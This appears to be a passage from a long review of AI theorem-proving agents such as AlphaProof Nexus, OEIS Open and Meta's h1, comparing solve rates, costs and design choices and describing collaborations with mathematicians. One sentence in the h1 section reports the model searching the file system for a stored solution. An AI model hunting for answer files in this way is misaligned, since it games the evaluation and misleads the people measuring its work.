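He conjectured that this is the eighth power of a series with only whole-number coefficients. That series begins 1 + 2x + 2234x². Most series have no such root. The eighth root of 1 + x, for instance, begins 1 + x/8.

The agent's proof uses the fact that the Apéry numbers alternately leave remainders 1 and 2 when divided by 3. Adding the top row of a grid to a lower row, or subtracting it, therefore makes every number in the lower row a multiple of 3. In the small grid, adding the rows gives 6 and 78. These steps don't change the determinant, so it contains a factor of 3 for every lower row, and replacing x with x/3 removes exactly those factors. Every Apéry number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so the determinant also contains a factor of 4 for every lower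 row.

Every coefficient after the first is therefore a multiple of 16. The case of 48 needs a separate check because one factor of 4 is not enough, but 48/3 is 16. Such a series always has a suitable eighth root. If the root is 1 + 2X, its eighth power is 1 + 16(X + 7X² + …), and one can solve for the coefficients of X one at a time without dividing.

### How much attention the conjectures had received

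Tsoukalas and colleagues write that both conjectures had probably received little attention. They see the benefit of proving them as certainty about something an expert already believed. For A051293, they think much of the work was finding the formula, and that the agent spared someone the tedious job of confirming it.

Adamczewski found that the 492 conjectures concern 444 sequences and have 127 proposers, though one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 percent of them. For 47 percent of the conjectures, the sequence's OEIS entry lists no links or references. This is only a rough guide to whether a conjecture has been studied, since a paper can cite a sequence without discussing the conjecture about it.

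### OEIS Open

In August 2026, Adamczewski published OEIS Open, a benchmark that tests general-purpose language models on the same 492 Lean statements. He also presented it in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026), a message to a mailing list about number sequences.

His agents are much simpler than DeepMind's. Each is a single language model in a loop with a command line, a text editor and a tool that shows how much time and money it has left. It can use Lean, Python and the algebra program SageMath, but it has no internet access. An attempt ends when the model proves or disproves the conjecture, reaches its spending cap or works for 72 hours. The cap was $50 per attempt for the full set and $200 per attempt for OEIS Open Lite, a random sample of 100 conjectures.

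| Model | All 492, $50 each | Random 100, $200 each |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 36–41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 36–41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not run | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5 | not run | 44% |

The ranges cover three versions of the agent. One had access to 476,000 mathematics papers and another could delegate work to subagents, but neither did better than the basic version. The share of solved conjectures rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

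Even so, the conjectures are far easier than the 68 Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, where the best model solved only two.

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 conjectures, more than three times DeepMind's 44. Its successful attempts cost $10 on average. DeepMind's team told Adamczewski that theirs had also cost roughly $10, with the hardest few costing up to about $50. These averages exclude failed attempts. If each of Claude's 345 failures used its full $50 budget, the whole run cost about $127 per resolved conjecture.

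Claude models also proved both conjectures described above, A051293 for $33 and A228143 for $23. They could not have copied DeepMind's proofs, because their training data predates the paper. Like DeepMind's, the proof of A051293 used roots of unity and arrived at the same sum. Of the 153 conjectures that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 resolved between them, only 16 cost more than A051293, so DeepMind's published example was one of the harder ones, at least for Claude.

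Adamczewski found only 38 OEIS proofs in DeepMind's public repository, although the paper describes all the Lean proofs as available. Outsiders cannot check the other six there.

### Why 44 and 147 are hard to compare

The two studies used the same Lean statements and the same proof checker, SafeVerify, but differed in most other respects:

| | AlphaProof Nexus | OEIS Open |
|---|---|---|
| Main language model | Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026 | Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026 |
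| Search | Subagents that share a pool of sketches | One agent working alone |
| Tools | Lean compiler, editing tool, AlphaProof | Lean, command line, text editor, Python, SageMath |
| Spending cap per conjecture | Not published | $50 or $200 |
| Human review of solved conjectures | Yes | No |

The newer models may explain much of the gap, because models currently improve a lot in three months. Neither study ran the same model in both designs.

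The tools matter because many OEIS conjectures are false. Of the 100 most expensive that the two Claude models resolved, 24 were disproofs, and most of those depended on a specific counterexample. For instance, Sun conjectured in 2015 that for any fixed whole number k, the sum of 1/(d + k) over all the divisors d of n is different for every n. But with k = 31, both n = 5 and n = 1829 give 17/288. A model with Python can search thousands of cases for such a coincidence before it writes any Lean. AlphaProof Nexus had no comparable tool for this. DeepMind doesn't say in its paper whether any of the 44 results were disproofs.

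Human review probably accounts for some of the difference too. Adamczewski used the Lean statements unchanged and did not check whether the conjectures were still open, so his totals include the faulty versions of A145062 and A383466. DeepMind counted only the 44 results that passed its review. Adamczewski understood from the paper that the reviewers had found no misformalizations among the solved conjectures, but the wording could also mean that they discarded some proofs and counted the rest. DeepMind has not published the number of proofs before review, which would be a fairer comparison with his 147.

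## Which parts of the system the results depend on

DeepMind used its most elaborate agent for both large runs, so those results don't show how much of the agent's design was needed. The team therefore tested all four agents on the nine Erdős statements already solved. The basic agent, which has only Gemini 3.1 Pro, an editing tool and the Lean compiler, also solved all nine.

### How the comparison worked

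In agents (C) and (D), which use the evolutionary search, ten subagents share one pool, so they have to run together. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave each of these agents ten attempts at every statement. In the basic agent (A) and in agent (B), which adds AlphaProof, the subagents never communicate, so the team could run 100 of them separately on each statement and sort them afterwards into groups of K, with K equal to 1, 3, 6 or 10. Each group represents one attempt by an agent with K subagents and succeeds if any member finds a proof. The solve rate is the share of groups that succeed.

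Larger groups have higher solve rates even though their subagents are no better. On problem 125, one of the basic agent's ten groups of ten succeeded. If only one subagent in that group found a proof, the solve rate was 1 percent for single subagents, 3 percent for groups of three and 10 percent for groups of ten. The effect is largest for problems of medium difficulty. If each subagent has a 15 percent chance of finding a proof, all ten in a group fail with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 percent, so about 80 percent of groups succeed.

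The cost of a successful group is the total cost of running all its subagents until the first proof. If ten subagents each use $5 of computing an hour and one finishes after six hours, the proof costs $300, including $270 for the nine subagents that found no proof. DeepMind calculated these costs from Google's public prices for Gemini. Measuring in dollars allows comparison between agents that use different models, which is necessary because the full-featured agent also uses Gemini 3.0 Flash to rate sketches. Every run had a limit of 48 hours.

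### Solve rates and costs

The solve rates for agents (A) and (B) in this table are for groups of ten, so all four agents have ten subagents. The last column gives the range of the cost axis on the paper's charts, which plot the mean cost of a successful attempt for every agent and group size.

| Statement | (A) basic | (B) AlphaProof only | (C) evolution only | (D) full-featured | Cost scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
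| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | $100–600 |
| 12(ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | $50–400 |
| 26, variant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | $50–250 |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% | $0–600 |
| 138, variant | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | $50–350 |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% | $200–1,000 |
| 741(i) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | $50–300 |
| 741(ii) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | $5–22.50 |
| 846 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | $50–300 |

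On problems 125 and 138, the full-featured agent's proofs cost between a fifth and a half as much as those of agents (A) and (B). On the other problems, they cost roughly twice as much. Running times followed much the same pattern. Costs also varied widely between successful runs on the same problem, and the scale on the chart of individual runs goes up to $1,750.

With ten attempts per agent, some of these differences could be luck. On problem 125, the full-featured agent succeeded five times and the basic agent once. If the two were equally good, six successes would split at least that unevenly in favour of the full-featured agent about 7 percent of the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap on problem 152, where the basic agent succeeded eight times and the full-featured agent once. If the agents were equally good, nine successes would split at least that unevenly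 in favour of the basic agent about 0.3 percent of the time.

The result for problem 152 also suggests that the agent was lucky to solve it in the original run on 353 statements. The same agent would probably solve some of the 344 failures on a second or third try. The original run was limited to 3,000 episodes instead of 48 hours, so the odds may have been slightly different.

### What AlphaProof and the shared pool add

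Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent makes little difference. Agents (A) and (B) performed about equally well on four of the six problems that Tsoukalas and colleagues discuss in detail, but agent (B) was more efficient on problems 12(ii) and 125.

Agent (C), which used evolutionary search without AlphaProof, never solved problem 125. On seven of the nine statements, it had a lower solve rate than the basic agent, which used no evolutionary search. Only the combination of evolutionary search and AlphaProof helped, and only on problems 125 and 138.

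One possible reason is that the full-featured agent shares AlphaProof's results through its cache and with its raters. Agent (C) has no such results, and its subagents can only pass on unfinished sketches. This is a guess, because the team did not test the cache and the raters separately.

DeepMind also varied the number of subagents in the full-featured agent. With only one, it did worse than the basic agent. A subagent therefore seems to do less well choosing a sketch from the pool than continuing from its own last sketch, unless several subagents are adding to the pool. Three or six subagents were cheaper than ten on the easier problems but no better on the hardest.

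### Smaller models and AlphaProof on its own

Changing the language model had a much larger effect than changing the agent's design. The team reran the basic agent with two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 100 subagents per problem and a limit of 24 hours. Neither model solved any of the nine problems. Gemini 3.0 Flash solved none even when it could call AlphaProof.

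AlphaProof alone solved none either. DeepMind let it search for about 64 hours per problem on a TPU, Google's AI chip, more than twice the TPU time it used per problem as a tool. AlphaProof can prove well-chosen subgoals, but for these problems it apparently needed Gemini to choose them. However, DeepMind did not try the more compute-intensive method from the Olympiad on the nine statements.

### What "a few hundred dollars per problem" leaves out

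Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of the Erdős proofs at a few hundred dollars per problem. The figure covers Gemini's work on successful attempts. The cost charts omit AlphaProof, which added about 27.5 TPU hours, or $60, per problem. According to the paper, including it would not change the ranking of the agents beyond the margin of error.

The reported cost also leaves out failed attempts at the same problem. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and each success costs $300 and each failure $500. The reported figure would be $300, but someone who kept running the agent until it found a proof would spend $800 on average.

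Averaging cost over successes alone can also make an agent look cheaper just because it runs more subagents. Moalla and colleagues, whose Meta prover h1 builds on DeepMind's basic agent, illustrate this with a made-up example. A single subagent finds a proof for $1 with probability 0.8, finds one for $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise spends $100 and fails. Its successes cost $12 on average. With two subagents in parallel, the average falls to $8, because a quick proof by one usually stops the other before it has spent much.

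The largest omission is the cost of searching the other 344 statements. DeepMind had to search all 353 to find the nine it could solve, and the paper acknowledges that this was a significant investment but doesn't give the cost. If every search had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or $11,800 for each solved statement. The actual cost may well be higher, since the failed searches all ran to their limit.

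Some other teams include failed attempts in their cost figures. *Numina Fuse* (2026), about a tool for translating mathematics into Lean, divides total spending by the number of lemmas proved. Calculated this way, DeepMind's cost per Erdős proof would be at least thousands of dollars, unless the failed searches were much cheaper than the successful ones. A few hundred dollars is a fair estimate of the cost of proving one of these nine statements again, now that the system is known to be capable of it.

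### Why the choice of problems matters

DeepMind chose the nine problems because the full-featured agent had already solved them, which gives that agent an advantage. If two equally good agents each had a 10 percent chance of solving any of 90 problems, the first might solve nine. If the second then tried only those nine, it would solve about one and look far worse than the first.

The basic agent, by contrast, solved all nine problems. On most of them, its solve rate was at least as high as the full-featured agent's, so those problems didn't need the extra features.

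But the comparison can't show how many of the 353 statements the basic agent would have solved. The basic agent might have missed a few that the full-featured agent solved, as it nearly did with problem 125. It might also have solved some of the 344 that the full-featured agent missed, which the low solve rate on problem 152 makes quite plausible. The only way to find out is to run the basic agent on the full list, and DeepMind has not reported doing so.

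### Whether better models make the machinery unnecessary

The basic agent's success surprised Tsoukalas and colleagues, who had chosen the full-featured agent for the large runs because simple loops had not done well on competition problems. They attribute the improvement to better language models and to the compiler feedback that keeps a model's reasoning on track. They expect the full-featured agent's remaining advantage on the hardest problems to shrink as models improve, and they see a general shift from specially trained provers to simple loops around general models.

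The basic agent failed completely with the smaller models but succeeded with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a simple loop depends on a strong model. Showing that the machinery matters less as models improve would require running both designs with weaker and stronger models and seeing the gap between them narrow, but DeepMind ran the full comparison with only one main model.

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the role of compiler feedback. It describes another prover built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly by researchers at Google. On 30 olympiad-style problems, Gemini solved six when it could submit 128 separate proofs of each without feedback. It solved 11 when it wrote a single proof and could revise it up to 20 times using Lean's error messages. Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model trained specially for Lean, solved three without feedback and two with it. Using error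 messages to revise a proof seems to be a different skill from writing Lean, and the general model was better at it.

### h1, a simple loop with better tools

The most direct test of DeepMind's inference came from Meta in October 2026. Moalla and colleagues connect it to the "bitter lesson", a phrase from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that general methods that benefit from more computation tend to beat methods built around human knowledge of a subject. A hand-designed scheme for breaking up and rating proofs is built around such knowledge.

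The team ran h1 with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the six Erdős problems charted in DeepMind's main text. They rebuilt the problem files from DeepMind's public repository, removing the proofs and hiding the answers. h1 had 16 attempts at each problem, with one agent per attempt and no internet access. The model sometimes used its Lean tool to search the file system for a stored solution, so the team told it in the prompt that there was none.

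On five of the six problems, a single h1 attempt did better than DeepMind's full-featured agent and cost less:

| Agent | Mean solve rate on five problems | Mean cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, groups of three | 75.4% | $191 |
| Full-featured agent, ten subagents | 76% | $317 |
| h1, single attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

Moalla and colleagues had to leave out problem 125 because h1 never solved it, and the average cost of a success is undefined without a success. That removes the problem where the full-featured agent has its clearest advantage in solve rate. With all six problems included, the agents are closer:

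| Attempts or subagents per group | h1 | Basic agent | Full-featured agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 36% | not comparable |
| 3 | 80% | 63% | not reported |
| 6 | 83% | 76% | not reported |
| 10 | 83% | 82% | 72% |

The full-featured agent's 72 percent is for one attempt with ten subagents. h1 gets within three points of that with a single agent, but it can't solve more than 83 percent, or five problems out of six, however many attempts it makes.

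All 16 of h1's attempts at problem 125 ended with Lean running out of time, an error h1 could not recover from. Moalla and colleagues describe this as a limitation of h1's connection to Lean. Because the timeouts don't show whether the model was close to a proof, they are weak evidence that a simple loop cannot solve the problem. DeepMind's basic agent did solve it, though rarely.

h1's lower costs do not come only from ignoring failures. On the five problems, its average spending was $138 per attempt with failures included. There is no such figure for AlphaProof Nexus, because DeepMind hasn't published what its failed attempts cost.

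### How much of h1 is simple

h1 has no rating scheme, no shared pool and no prescribed way to divide up a proof. It does have a carefully designed set of tools for searching Mathlib, testing fragments of code and inspecting goals, and these matter a great deal. On 100 problems from the Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, h1 with Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 with all its tools and 49 when it could only edit and check its file. Any one of the search tools was enough to recover most of the difference.

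AxProverBase, another simple loop, solved only 18 of the same 100 problems with the same model and a $20 limit per problem. It rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, while h1 keeps a file and makes small edits to it.

The prompts also affect the results. h1's prompt includes an instruction not to give up because a problem is open. On the six Erdős problems, one attempt with the detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts, with each attempt limited to $150. DeepMind's basic agent has similar encouragement in its prompt but no dedicated search tools, which may explain part of the gap between its results and h1's.

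h1 and AlphaProof Nexus differ in what people designed, not only in how much. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that people designed h1's tools too, but they argue that this effort is better spent on giving the model good access to Lean than on telling it how to search for a proof.

Results from h1 also give some evidence about what happens when the model improves. MerLean, a prover that repeatedly splits theorems into smaller ones, solved 10 of 23 graduate-level theorems using Claude Opus 4.7. h1 solved nine with the same model. Its 11 failed attempts at a theorem about groups, which MerLean had proved, cost $6,000 in total. h1 solved 13 theorems with the newer Opus 4.8 and 14, including the theorem about groups, with GPT-5.6 Sol.

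A stronger model therefore made up for the lack of a special procedure, as DeepMind had predicted. But MerLean was not run with the stronger models, and Moalla and colleagues expect that it would have improved too. Like DeepMind's experiment, this one doesn't show whether the gap between the two designs would close.

h1 has also had some success on problems that no other agent had selected for it. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it settled eight of 236 statements marked as open in Formal Conjectures, or 3.4 percent, although the team had to correct two of the eight statements first. One of its results is that W(k)/2^k grows without limit, the question about van der Waerden numbers that Campos, Fox and Schildkraut also answered. The rate is close to the 2.5 percent that AlphaProof Nexus achieved, but the model was newer and the list of problems was different. Adamczewski's OEIS Open, where a simple loop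 with newer models solved far more conjectures than AlphaProof Nexus had, leaves the same uncertainty.

### Evidence that structure still helps

LEAP, the prover that Kung and colleagues built, solved all nine of DeepMind's Erdős problems, including Problem 125, without AlphaProof or any other specially trained prover. But LEAP is more complex than a simple loop, because it keeps a graph of everything it has tried. Each goal in the graph can have several alternative plans, and each plan depends on a set of lemmas. When two plans need the same lemma, LEAP has to prove it only once.

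To measure the benefit of sharing lemmas, the team built a version that treats each plan separately. On two sets of 30 olympiad-style problems, the full version solved 25 problems in the easier set and 17 in the harder set, compared with 22 and 12 without sharing.

LEAP also has a second language model review each plan before adding it to the graph. Without this reviewer, LEAP failed eight times on a Putnam problem that it had previously solved within two attempts. In one of the failures, it unfolded the definitions in a goal, then folded them back up in the next lemma and ended up with the original goal. AlphaProof Nexus often got stuck in a similar way, despite its raters.

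Kung and colleagues tried only the nine Erdős problems that DeepMind had already solved, and they give no costs or solve rates for them. Their result still shows that problem 125 can be solved without AlphaProof. It also fits the idea that sharing proved lemmas helps on that problem. LEAP and the full-featured agent both share them, while agent (C), which shares only unfinished sketches, never solved the problem.

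A system's structure can also reduce its cost. *LEVER* (2026) compares its prover, which plans its search around cost, with a publicly released NearAI agent that carries the full problem context through every step. Both used the same model and had a budget of $3 for each of 80 problems. LEVER solved 96.3 percent of the problems and the NearAI agent solved 80 percent, and LEVER cost 34 percent less. The NearAI agent wrote less text, but it read 42 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem because it kept rereading the same context.

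A simple loop can avoid some of that expense by summarizing its progress and starting a fresh conversation more often. On the 100 Putnam problems, h1 solved 72 when it did this at least every 10 turns and 60 when it could go up to 200 turns without doing so. Part of LEVER's advantage may therefore come from shorter prompts rather than from how it organizes the search.

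## Use in research with mathematicians

In the two large runs, mathematicians had little to do until the agent had found a proof. DeepMind also used AlphaProof Nexus in smaller projects, where people picked a particular problem, read what the agent produced and sometimes changed the question before trying again. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe such projects in optimization, algebraic geometry, additive combinatorics, graph theory and quantum optics.

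### Optimization: a schedule and its proof

In many problems in game theory and machine learning, two players compete over a function L(x, y). One player chooses x to make L small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The solution is a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The project dealt with the case in which L is convex in x and concave in y, so any point where the slope is zero is a solution.

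The obvious method is gradient descent ascent, in which both players repeatedly take a small step in their own best direction. It fails even for L = xy, whose solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, players who start at (1, 0) move first to (1, 0.1). Every step increases their squared distance from the solution by 1 percent, so they spiral outwards.

Anchored gradient descent ascent adds a pull towards the starting point:

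```
next point = current point − α × slope + β × (start − current point)
```

Here "slope" has its sign reversed for the player who wants L to be large. The step size α and the pull β both shrink as the number of steps t grows, and how they shrink determines how well the method works. In 2019, Ernest Ryu, Kun Yuan and Wotao Yin proved that the squared slope falls at least as fast as 1/t^(2−2p), for any p between 1/2 and 1. This rate approaches 1/t as p approaches 1/2, but their proof did not cover p = 1/2, and nobody knew whether the method could reach 1/t.

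DeepMind's team let the agent choose the schedule along with the proof, and it settled on

```
α = 1 / (K√(t + γ))        β = γ / (t + γ)        with γ at least 2
```

where K limits how quickly the slope can change from point to point. With this schedule the squared slope is at most a constant divided by t. Tsoukalas and colleagues call the schedule novel, though it has the same powers of t as the 2019 schedule would have at p = 1/2, with different constants. The proof was probably the harder part.

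Ryu, Yuan and Yin had modelled the steps as continuous motion, but the agent worked with the steps directly. It first showed that the players' distance from the solution never exceeds √12 (about 3.5) times their starting distance. It then showed that the step length shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. Finally, it rearranged the update rule to express the slope in terms of the latest step and the pull, both of which it had already bounded.

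The result appeared in April 2026, before DeepMind announced AlphaProof Nexus by name. In *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026) credited an unnamed AI agent with the proof and used Gemini to help turn it into prose. The prose version justifies one estimate only for large t and refers readers to the Lean file for the rest.

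Later that month, two Yale researchers, Cai and Zheng (2026), filled that gap by hand. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent* proves a version of the estimate for every t in a few lines. It also extends the result to problems with constraints, such as a rule that x can't be negative, which Ryu, Yuan and Yin had suggested as future work. Cai and Zheng kept the agent's schedule and the three steps of its proof. Neither works at DeepMind, so this is good evidence that the proof was useful to other researchers. A June 2026 paper, *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method*, also cites the result.

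It did not produce the fastest algorithm for these problems. Yoon and Ryu's *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2021) had already reached a rate of 1/t² with a different anchored method, and Cai and Zheng note that this rate is the best possible.

| Method | Bound on the squared slope | Steps needed to make the bound 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored method, 2019 bound with p = 0.6 | 1/t^0.8 | 316 times as many |
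| Anchored method, agent's bound | 1/t | 100 times as many |
| Yoon and Ryu's method | 1/t² | 10 times as many |

The simpler method computes the slope only once per step. Surina and colleagues argue that this makes it more stable when the slopes are noisy estimates, as they usually are in machine learning. But their theorem assumes exact slopes, so it doesn't show that the method has this advantage.

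### Algebraic geometry: counting divisors

The team gave the agent eight problems, from textbook-style exercises to open questions. The agent solved two of the four open problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe one of these, a problem about pure O-sequences.

A pure O-sequence lists how many different divisors a set of monomials of the same degree has in each degree. For example, xyz and xz² have one divisor of degree 0 (the number 1), three of degree 1 (x, y, z), four of degree 2 (xy, xz, yz, z²) and two of degree 3 (themselves), which gives the sequence 1, 3, 4, 2. This example comes from Zanello (2022), *Log-concavity of level Hilbert functions and pure O-sequences*. The number of variables is the codimension, here 3, and the number of starting monomials is the type, here 2.

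A sequence is log-concave if the square of each term is at least the product of its two neighbours. The example is log-concave, since 3² is at least 1 × 4 and 4² is at least 3 × 2. Zanello proved that every pure O-sequence of type 1 is log-concave, and that some sequences from two monomials in four or more variables are not. The agent proved that sequences from two monomials in three variables, the main case he left open, are log-concave.

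Its proof splits the divisors into two groups. In the example, xyz has 1, 3, 3 and 1 divisors of degrees 0 to 3. The only divisors of xz² not already counted are z² and xz², which are z² times the divisors of x. They add 0, 0, 1 and 1 to those counts, for totals of 1, 3, 4 and 2.

With three variables, the leftover divisors always have this simple form. For two distinct monomials of the same degree, the differences between their exponents add up to zero, so one must have a larger exponent in exactly one variable. With four variables, each monomial could have the larger exponent in two variables, so the split no longer works.

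Both groups give log-concave sequences, but the sum of two log-concave sequences isn't always log-concave. For instance, 1, 1, 1 plus 1, 2, 4 is 2, 3, 5, and 3² is less than 2 × 5. The agent therefore examined how the counts grow from one degree to the next. Log-concavity follows immediately wherever the growth isn't speeding up. Elsewhere the growth can increase by at most 1 for each group, or 2 in total, and the agent checked the possibilities in five cases. The prose version of the proof takes about six pages.

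According to the main text of the DeepMind paper, this had been a well-known open question for about fifteen years, while the supplement gives "over a decade". The published record suggests that the question about log-concavity may be more recent. Boij, Migliore and colleagues proved in *On the shape of a pure O-sequence* (2010) that these sequences rise and then fall without rising again, which is a weaker property. Iarrobino wrote in *Log-concave Gorenstein sequences* (2022) that it remained to be seen whether they were log-concave, and Zanello describes that paper as the start of systematic work on log-concavity in this area. The fifteen-year figure roughly matches how long mathematicians had been closely studying the shape of these sequences.

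### Additive combinatorics: Green's problem 57

Ben Green asked, in Problem 57 on his list, whether two definitions of a space of "quadratically structured" functions on an Abelian group give the same space. An Abelian group is a set whose elements can be added and subtracted much like ordinary numbers, such as the hours on a clock.

The agent first solved a version in which the functions take real values. Green then told the team that he had meant complex values, so the proof did not answer his question. The agent could not immediately prove the complex version.

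Numerical calculations then suggested that the two spaces differ for the cyclic group of order 3, which consists of the remainders 0, 1 and 2 with addition modulo 3. The calculations also produced a separating functional, a rule that assigns a number to every function. If it assigns some function in one space a higher number than every function in the other, the spaces must be different.

The calculations used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so they were not a proof. The team stated in Lean that this example disproves the complex version, and the agent proved the statement, so the answer to Green's question is no.

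The decisive idea here was the counterexample, which Tsoukalas and colleagues do not credit the agent with finding. They say the agent "helped resolve" the problem, which is fair. After Green had corrected the question and other calculations had supplied the example, the agent turned convincing numerical evidence into a proof. The preprint announced a separate paper by Moritz Firsching and Bogdan Georgiev on the result.

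### Graph theory: conjectures from computers

A graph here is a set of dots, some of which are joined by links. Suppose someone makes a card for each dot, showing the graph without that dot and its links, and shuffles the unlabelled cards. The reconstruction conjecture is that the cards always determine the original graph if it has at least three dots. The conjecture is one of the oldest open problems in combinatorics.

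Experiments with AlphaEvolve helped the team formulate two variants for bipartite graphs, whose dots form two groups with links only between the groups. The experiments also suggested an algorithm for reconstructing the graph. The agent fully proved one variant.

Its proof starts by counting links. In a graph with five dots, each link appears on three of the five cards, because the cards for its two ends leave it out. If the cards have 18 links in total, the graph must have 6, so a card with 4 links is missing a dot that had 2. The agent extended this argument to work out how many links each of the missing dot's neighbours had, and then how many each of their neighbours had.

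To identify individual dots from these numbers, the theorem assumes that no two dots have both the same number of links and neighbours with the same numbers of links. This excludes every graph with symmetry, because two dots that could trade places would have identical numbers. The theorem also assumes that the graph stays in one piece when any single dot is removed. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are strong, so the result is still far from the full conjecture.

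The agent did not prove that the reconstruction algorithm works, but according to Tsoukalas and colleagues, its sketches clarified the problem's structure and led to simpler versions of the conjectures that AlphaEvolve had suggested. When the preprint came out, a paper on this work was in preparation.

The other graph problem came from Graffiti, a program that generates conjectures, and dates from 1996. It concerns spanning trees, which connect all the dots of a graph using some of its links and no loops. A leaf of the tree is a dot with only one link. The agent proved that every connected graph has a spanning tree with at least this many leaves:

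```
2 × (average local independence number − 1)
```

A dot's local independence number is the largest number of its neighbours with no two linked to each other. In a ring of four or more dots, every dot has two neighbours that aren't linked to each other, so the average local independence number is 2 and the formula gives 2. Every spanning tree of the ring is a path with exactly two leaves, so the bound can't be improved for rings.

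The paper's main text states the bound using the maximum local independence number over all dots, but the theorem in the supplement uses the average. The version with the maximum fails for a star with three points. The centre has a local independence number of 3, which would give a lower bound of four leaves, but the star has only three. The average is 1.5, which gives a lower bound of one.

The proof is short and elementary. Starting with the link between any two linked dots, one can build a spanning tree by attaching all their other neighbours, each of which leads to a separate leaf. If no spanning tree has many leaves, then no two linked dots can have many neighbours in total. The agent used this limit to show that dots with unusually high values must have neighbours with low values, which keeps the average down.

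### Quantum optics: a limit on entangled photons

The work with Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, has produced the most detailed follow-up paper. The paper is about Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger (GHZ) states, in which N photons will all be found in the same one of D possible modes, but which mode is undecided until someone measures them. Physicists can make some of these states using sources that emit photons in pairs. In 2017, Krenn and others asked which combinations of N and D are possible with such sources and standard optical equipment.

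Krenn, Firsching and colleagues (2026), in *A Tensor-Algebraic No-Go Theorem for High-Dimensional Photonic Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger States*, translate the question into one about graphs. Each dot is a photon's path, each link is a possible photon pair, and the colour at each end of a link represents the mode of the photon in that path. Every link has a complex number as its weight. If a detector finds exactly one photon in every path, the pairs must form a perfect matching, which is a set of links that covers each dot once.

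Several matchings can produce the same colours. The total for those colours comes from multiplying the weights within each matching and adding the products, which may cancel. A GHZ state requires this total to be 1 when all the dots have the same colour and 0 otherwise.

With four photons, there are three ways to pair the dots. Giving each pairing its own colour produces a GHZ state with three modes. The same approach can't produce four modes because there is no fourth pairing, but a more complicated design might still work through cancellation. Ruling this out means showing that 256 equations in 96 unknown weights have no solution.

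The conjecture was that four photons allow at most three modes, and six or more photons at most two. Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that the agent had settled the cases in which the number of photons, N, and the number of modes, D, are both 4, both 6 or both 10. The case of 4 had already been proved by computer algebra in 2023, according to the table of earlier results in Krenn and colleagues' paper. In the same paper, published in November 2026, they present a proof the agent found for every even N from 4 upwards.

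The idea is to find a weighted sum that must be zero for any state made from photon pairs but isn't zero for the GHZ state. With four photons and four modes, photon 1 must be paired with photon 2, 3 or 4. For each possible partner, one adds up the weights of its links with photon 1, separately for each colour the partner could have. One then chooses multipliers that make those totals cancel. In an example from the paper, the numbers are:

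| Partner | Totals for colours 0, 1, 2, 3 | Multipliers | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon 2 | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 2, 0, −1, 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Photon 3 | 1, 1, 0, 3 | 3, 0, 0, −1 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Photon 4 | 1, 1, 4, 5 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Every perfect matching pairs photon 1 with one of these partners, so every matching contributes zero. In the GHZ state, all photons have the same colour, so the sum is the product of the three multipliers for each colour, added together. Colour 0 gives 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, and the other colours give 0 because each has a multiplier of 0. The sum is 6 for the GHZ state and 0 for any state the graph can produce, so the graph can't produce the GHZ state.

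Such multipliers always exist because there are four colours and only three partners. A partner can rule out a colour only if all its other totals are zero, so each partner rules out at most one colour, and at least one remains. With three colours, the partners can rule out all of them, which fits the fact that a three-mode state exists.

Krenn and colleagues rewrote this proof for readers and extended it to cases with more modes than photons. They also interpreted it physically, as a set of measurements with an outcome that is possible for the GHZ state but impossible for any state made from photon pairs. They describe the underlying mathematics as surprisingly simple. Another November paper, *Unbounded GHZ dimension from fixed-order multiphoton sources* (2026), already cites the theorem.

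Others have since used different AI tools to improve on the agent's result, which Krenn and colleagues date to April 2026. In July, Kenta Kitamura used GPT-5.6 Sol to lower the limit to N − 2 modes for six or more photons. In September, Rishi Rajasekaran used Codex and Claude to prove the limit of two modes, which completes the proof of the conjecture. Both proofs are formally verified. The table in Krenn and colleagues' paper lists them, but the paper's text still describes the cases between three modes and N − 1 as open.

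This sequence is the closest any of the projects comes to a comparison with other tools, and it suggests that AlphaProof Nexus was not essential for this problem. The comparison is loose because the later work used newer models and could build on the first result. Krenn and colleagues also note that nobody has yet put the later proofs into a form that people can easily understand, as they did with the agent's proof.

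### The value of unfinished proofs

Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their mathematician collaborators understood problems better after reading the agent's attempts, even when it failed to prove the claim. A plausible reason is that Lean has already checked the rest of the proof sketch, so a mathematician can concentrate on the unproved subgoals.

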